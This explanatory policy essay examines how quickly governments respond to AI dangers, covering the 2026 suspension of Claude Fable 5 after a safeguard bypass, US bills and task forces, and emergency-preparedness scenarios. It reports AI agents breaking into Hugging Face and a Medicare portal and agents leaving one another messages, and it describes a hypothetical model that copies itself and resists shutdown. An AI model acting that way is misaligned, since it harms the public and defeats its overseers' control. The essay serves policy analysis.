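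| Substitutes that industry can sell | Ozone | Partly met | Companies can sell a model with stronger safeguards or hold back some abilities, but users can sometimes get round the safeguards |

The missing condition, required approval before sale, was the most important one in the thalidomide case. It lets officials block a product because the evidence is poor, without having to find the danger themselves. This would be especially useful with AI, because a clean test result proves little.

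But requiring approval can also delay useful drugs or keep them off the market. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably more effective. Patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug are harder to identify than babies injured by a harmful one. An AI regulator with the FDA's powers would probably also delay some useful, harmless models. It would also need a clear standard of evidence, but AI researchers don't yet agree on what would show that a frontier model is safe.

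An AI model can be easier to withdraw than drugs or CFCs were. If it runs only on its developer's computers, the company can switch it off for every customer at once, whereas the FDA had to send inspectors to collect thalidomide from doctors across the country. But if people have already downloaded the model, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

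## How fast and how far have governments acted on AI?

The fastest government action against an AI model so far took about a day. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By that night the company had switched both off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The order is the best evidence that governments would step in if they thought an AI system was dangerous.

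### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 9 June the company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from unnamed sources:

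- On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.
- Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
- At 1pm, by an Anthropic source's account, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.
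- At about 5.30pm, the White House sent a letter imposing export controls.
- By about 10pm, users had lost access.

The order came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive technology. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known of its kind, and Tom's Hardware noted that earlier controls had applied to AI hardware.

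The public evidence for the order is weak. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

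An administration official told Axios that the government treated Fable 5 differently because other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A small hole in a model's safeguards could matter more if the model is more capable. But the government published no detailed evidence at the time, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had found a serious danger or overreacted to a minor one.

The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos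 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the models would reach the wrong hands. He also wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Another company could not tell from either phrase what it would have to do to avoid or lift such an order.

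The case shows that an American government that wants to act can find the legal power within hours, even without a law on AI safety. It is much weaker evidence that officials would notice a danger themselves. Anthropic says the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had also told officials the release date several times and that they had not objected. Officials acted only after companies called them, and the public had been using the model for three days by the time it went offline.

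Italy had done something similar three years earlier. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked the chatbot in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The Italian authority was enforcing privacy law and did not claim that the model had dangerous abilities. But in both countries, officials acted fast because they used an existing law written for another purpose.

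### Three delays

A government can lose time noticing a danger, deciding what to do, and putting the decision into effect. The first delay covers the steps from getting the facts to warning the people in charge, and the second covers finding the legal power and choosing to use it. The third comes after the five steps, because a signed law protects nobody until companies have to obey it.

| Danger | Noticing | Deciding | Putting into effect |
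|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's weak point | 2 days after release, through Amazon | Less than a day | About 5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | None, since Anthropic warned officials before announcing it | 56 days from the announcement to the executive order | About 2 months until the White House finished its testing framework |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 10 days until OpenAI's role was known | 70 days to the White House accord | No legal duty to put into effect |
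| OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 83 days | Less than a day after officials confirmed the flaw | The same day |

The longest delay came at a different stage in each case. Australian officials took the portal offline promptly, but only after OpenAI told them about it, so faster lawmaking would not have helped. Better detection would have done little for American officials, who knew about Mythos early and then took eight weeks to settle on a voluntary scheme.

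### Why governments tend to act late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described one reason new technologies are hard to control. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

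Anthropic switched off Fable 5 under a government order three days after its release. If hospitals and banks had built their systems on it for two years, the same order would have done far more damage, and officials might not have dared to give it. Pre-release testing is meant to avoid this dilemma by revealing a model's dangers while change is still easy. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that people can reverse later, since their forecasts will often be wrong. For AI, that favours models that stay on the developer's own computers.

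If early warnings are unpersuasive, governments may act only after a shock. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied such shocks, or focusing events, in *After Disaster* (1997). He counted an event only if it was sudden, fairly rare, and became known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that a shock does not change policy by itself, but is much more likely to do so if an organised group already has a solution to offer. After American earthquakes, seismologists and engineers pressed for safer buildings and more research. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so Congress mostly discussed relief money. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. A draft of the Oil Pollution Act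 was largely ready by then, but the president did not sign the act until 17 months after the spill.

Public attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public becomes alarmed, learns how much a solution would cost and gradually loses interest. Agencies and programmes created when alarm is highest often survive after interest fades, so what a government sets up in those few months matters a lot.

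The AI incidents of 2026 only partly fit Birkland's definition. The Hugging Face attack was sudden, and the public heard about it within days. But many of the other break-ins did little visible harm, and companies disclosed them one at a time, months later, so politicians had no single moment when everyone was paying attention.

Interest in AI has faded in Washington before. After ChatGPT appeared, Senate leaders held nine private forums on AI in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that these produced a report mainly about funding, while bills on political deepfakes, high-risk systems and privacy failed despite support from both parties. They had objected to the private format from the start and blame it for part of the failure. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report safety tests to the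 government, but President Trump cancelled it soon after returning to office.

### From Mythos to the Super Intelligence Force

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks later, on 2 June. That is quick for a government, even with a 12-day delay after he called off the first signing. But it was quick partly because the order asks little of companies, which can decline to take part in the testing.

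The response to the July break-ins was slower. On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but the accord can't be enforced in court. The break-ins were probably not the only cause of the accord, since the heads of several AI companies had also been calling publicly for slower development.

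Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI. He put Jay Clayton in charge, who oversees the American intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. Clayton is a lawyer who once led the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he has never been an AI researcher or technology executive. His vice-chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump said the group would also hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

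The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the count began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, almost seven months after the attack on Hugging Face. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the group will review how companies report hacks and other incidents and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Officials also said the group would leave industry mainly responsible for managing the risks. The group can be useful, especially if it clarifies who should report what to whom, but its job is to advise, and it is allowed to take longer than 120 days.

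Clayton had already rejected a pause on AI in an interview on 30 September, arguing that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with its harms. He compared AI to aviation, where America had "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The comparison works against him, because the Air Commerce Act of 1926 promoted flying but also required federal licences for pilots and aircraft. In 1996, after a fatal crash in Florida, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation from the FAA's mandate.

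Two other federal bodies do have compulsory powers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents, so its investigation may show officials facts that companies would rather not disclose. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, with a focus on foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraud. This remit covers misuse by people better than it covers a model that breaks into a website on its own.

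### Congress before and after the midterms

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The most ambitious bipartisan effort was in the Senate, where negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

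Democrats then won both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and much of the anger may have been about electricity bills. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, and on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that deals partly with the centres' energy costs. Data centres face the kind of organised opposition that Birkland thought important, from people who object to specific buildings.

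Among the pending bills, two would give officials emergency powers:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". It would also require companies to report incidents.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

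The first would be much more useful against a hidden danger, because officials could act before anyone was hurt and could reach a model that only its maker uses. They would still have to find out about the danger in time.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Trump could also veto either bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, so an override would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

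Some Republicans may be willing to cooperate on catastrophic risk. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats disagree about who should write the laws, and Senator John Hickenlooper's proposal for a special AI committee would take work from committee heads who already have plans. In the House, more than two dozen members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction, but it can only inform Congress and has no power over companies.

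The US government can still issue binding rules within weeks. On 29 October the New York Times published allegations about links between the chip-maker Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. On 16 November the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent such chips abroad, and a week later it put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Officials may have been preparing both steps already. Unlike the agent break-ins, this case involved a scandal that both parties wanted to act on, an agency with the necessary power and several bills already written.

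### Other governments

The European Union took years to make binding rules on AI. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the text had no rules for general-purpose models, which few politicians had heard of. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for these models. The act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

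China moved faster, with binding rules for public chatbots taking effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Developers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In July 2026, China added rules for AI systems that simulate human companionship. These rules show that a government can act quickly when it wants to control something, but much of what they control is political speech. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to open a channel for discussing AI incidents, but the agreement is not binding.

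Britain's government promised in July 2024 to introduce laws for developers of the most powerful models, but its official AI update of September 2026 still listed no such bill. Australia considered compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI but dropped the plan in December 2025, relying instead on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. The parliamentary hearing on the Medicare breach created no new duties for companies.

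| Step | Does it bind AI companies? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on public AI services, from 2023 | Yes | In force |
| British law on the most powerful models, promised in 2024 | It would | No bill by September |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | No | White House finished the testing framework in August but kept it unpublished |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Yes | Lifted on 30 June |
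| Illinois law on outside audits, July | Yes | Audits begin in 2028 |
| EU enforcement of rules on general-purpose models, August | Yes | In force |
| White House accord, 29 September | No | Six companies have signed |
| FTC investigation, confirmed 30 September | It can make them hand over documents | An investigation, with no new rule |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | No | Report due about 1 February 2027 |
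| Justice Department task force, 5 November | Only through existing laws | Newly formed |
| Federal law on frontier models | It would | Several bills, none passed |

Of the American federal steps, only the export controls stopped anyone from using a model, and they lasted 18 days.

### Legal time and technical time

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed one of the strictest American AI laws. It requires large developers to pay for outside audits beginning in 2028, about 18 months after the signing. The delay is reasonable because there are few qualified AI auditors and hurried audits might be worthless, but the models will change in the meantime.

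One measure of AI progress is the length of task that models can complete. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. If that length doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months (4.5 doublings). At that rate, if a model could do a two-day job when Illinois passed its law, its successors would be able to do a nine-week job when the audits began.

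The four-month rate is very uncertain. UK AISI and Anthropic both gave figures of about four months in 2026. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but over the whole period from 2019 it was closer to seven months. Small differences in the rate have a large effect over 18 months:

| Doubling time | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|
| 89 days | About 71-fold |
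| 4 months | About 23-fold |
| 7 months | About 6-fold |

METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it's unclear how fast the newest models are improving. Progress could slow, and a model that can work on a task 23 times as long isn't 23 times as dangerous. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the first auditors in Illinois will examine models that can do much longer jobs than the ones lawmakers had in mind.

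A law can allow for this by setting duties that apply to whatever model exists at the time, such as reporting serious incidents within 72 hours. Such duties become outdated much more slowly than fixed tests and thresholds.

### Preparing for an emergency

Governments can shorten the second and third delays by deciding in advance what they would do. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for this, using three hypothetical emergencies to look for gaps in the US government's defences.

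In the first scenario, a company uses a new model to automate its own AI research, and progress becomes about ten times faster. Safety staff ask for a pause, but the leaders refuse because they fear a less careful competitor. The model learns to copy itself and resist shutdown, and within days or months the company loses control. The researchers want the government, within 48 hours of seeing the warning signs, to stop further development, secure the model's weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.

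In the second scenario, the developer does pause, because it has no adequate safeguards, but a foreign state steals the weights with help from an insider. In the third, a company publishes its weights after tests suggest that the safeguards work. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around them, and the model helps people make biological weapons.

A quick reaction would do little good once a model's weights have been stolen or published, since no government can recall them. Officials would have to act beforehand, by guarding the data centre or restricting publication. That makes waiting for a clear sign of danger much less attractive.

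Wasil and colleagues divide the government's task into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials and responding. They thought escalation could fail because a junior official might not know whom to tell, or because a senior one might not see why an AI model's research skills were a threat. Escalation was later a problem when OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach took nine days to pass through the Australian government.

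Their recommendations include monthly interviews with researchers at the three to five leading developers, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, and inspectors based inside companies, as at American nuclear plants. They also want an emergency office with written plans, agreed triggers for using them, and regular drills. Interviews look especially cheap and promising. In late May 2026, staff at OpenAI noticed agents leaving one another messages. An official who asked them that month what had surprised them might have heard about it seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

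The study can't show that these measures would work. Its scenarios rest on disputed assumptions, for example that AI could rapidly speed up AI research, and it calls the details of its own AI takeover story "quite unlikely". Employees may also be less frank with an inspector than with each other. But most of the proposals would be useful in less extreme emergencies too, and it is much better to find out in a drill than in a real attack that nobody knows who is in charge.

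### The harm that haste can do

Anthropic said the Fable 5 order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow weakness, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. The order cut off UK AISI, as well as security staff who used Fable 5 to find flaws in their own software.

When Italy blocked ChatGPT, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. More people also began using tools that hide a user's location, which can get around the block.

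Eighteen days without a model is a small harm if the danger is a catastrophe, and officials who wait for certainty will sometimes act too late. The bigger risk is how companies react to a mistaken order. One person told Axios that the Fable 5 action amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. Some might test more carefully, while others might tell officials less. The warnings about Fable 5 also came from other companies, including Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its own AI models. There is no public evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a government that removes products within a day of a phone call gives companies a way to hurt their competitors.

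An agreed scale of severity would reduce this risk. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. It would score how much more a method lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's method would have scored low on the first measure. Governments would need their own version, since these companies would be writing the standard for their own products.

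Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a process could still be quick. A law could let officials suspend a model immediately, but the order would lapse after, say, two weeks unless they showed their evidence to a judge or an independent panel with the right clearances.
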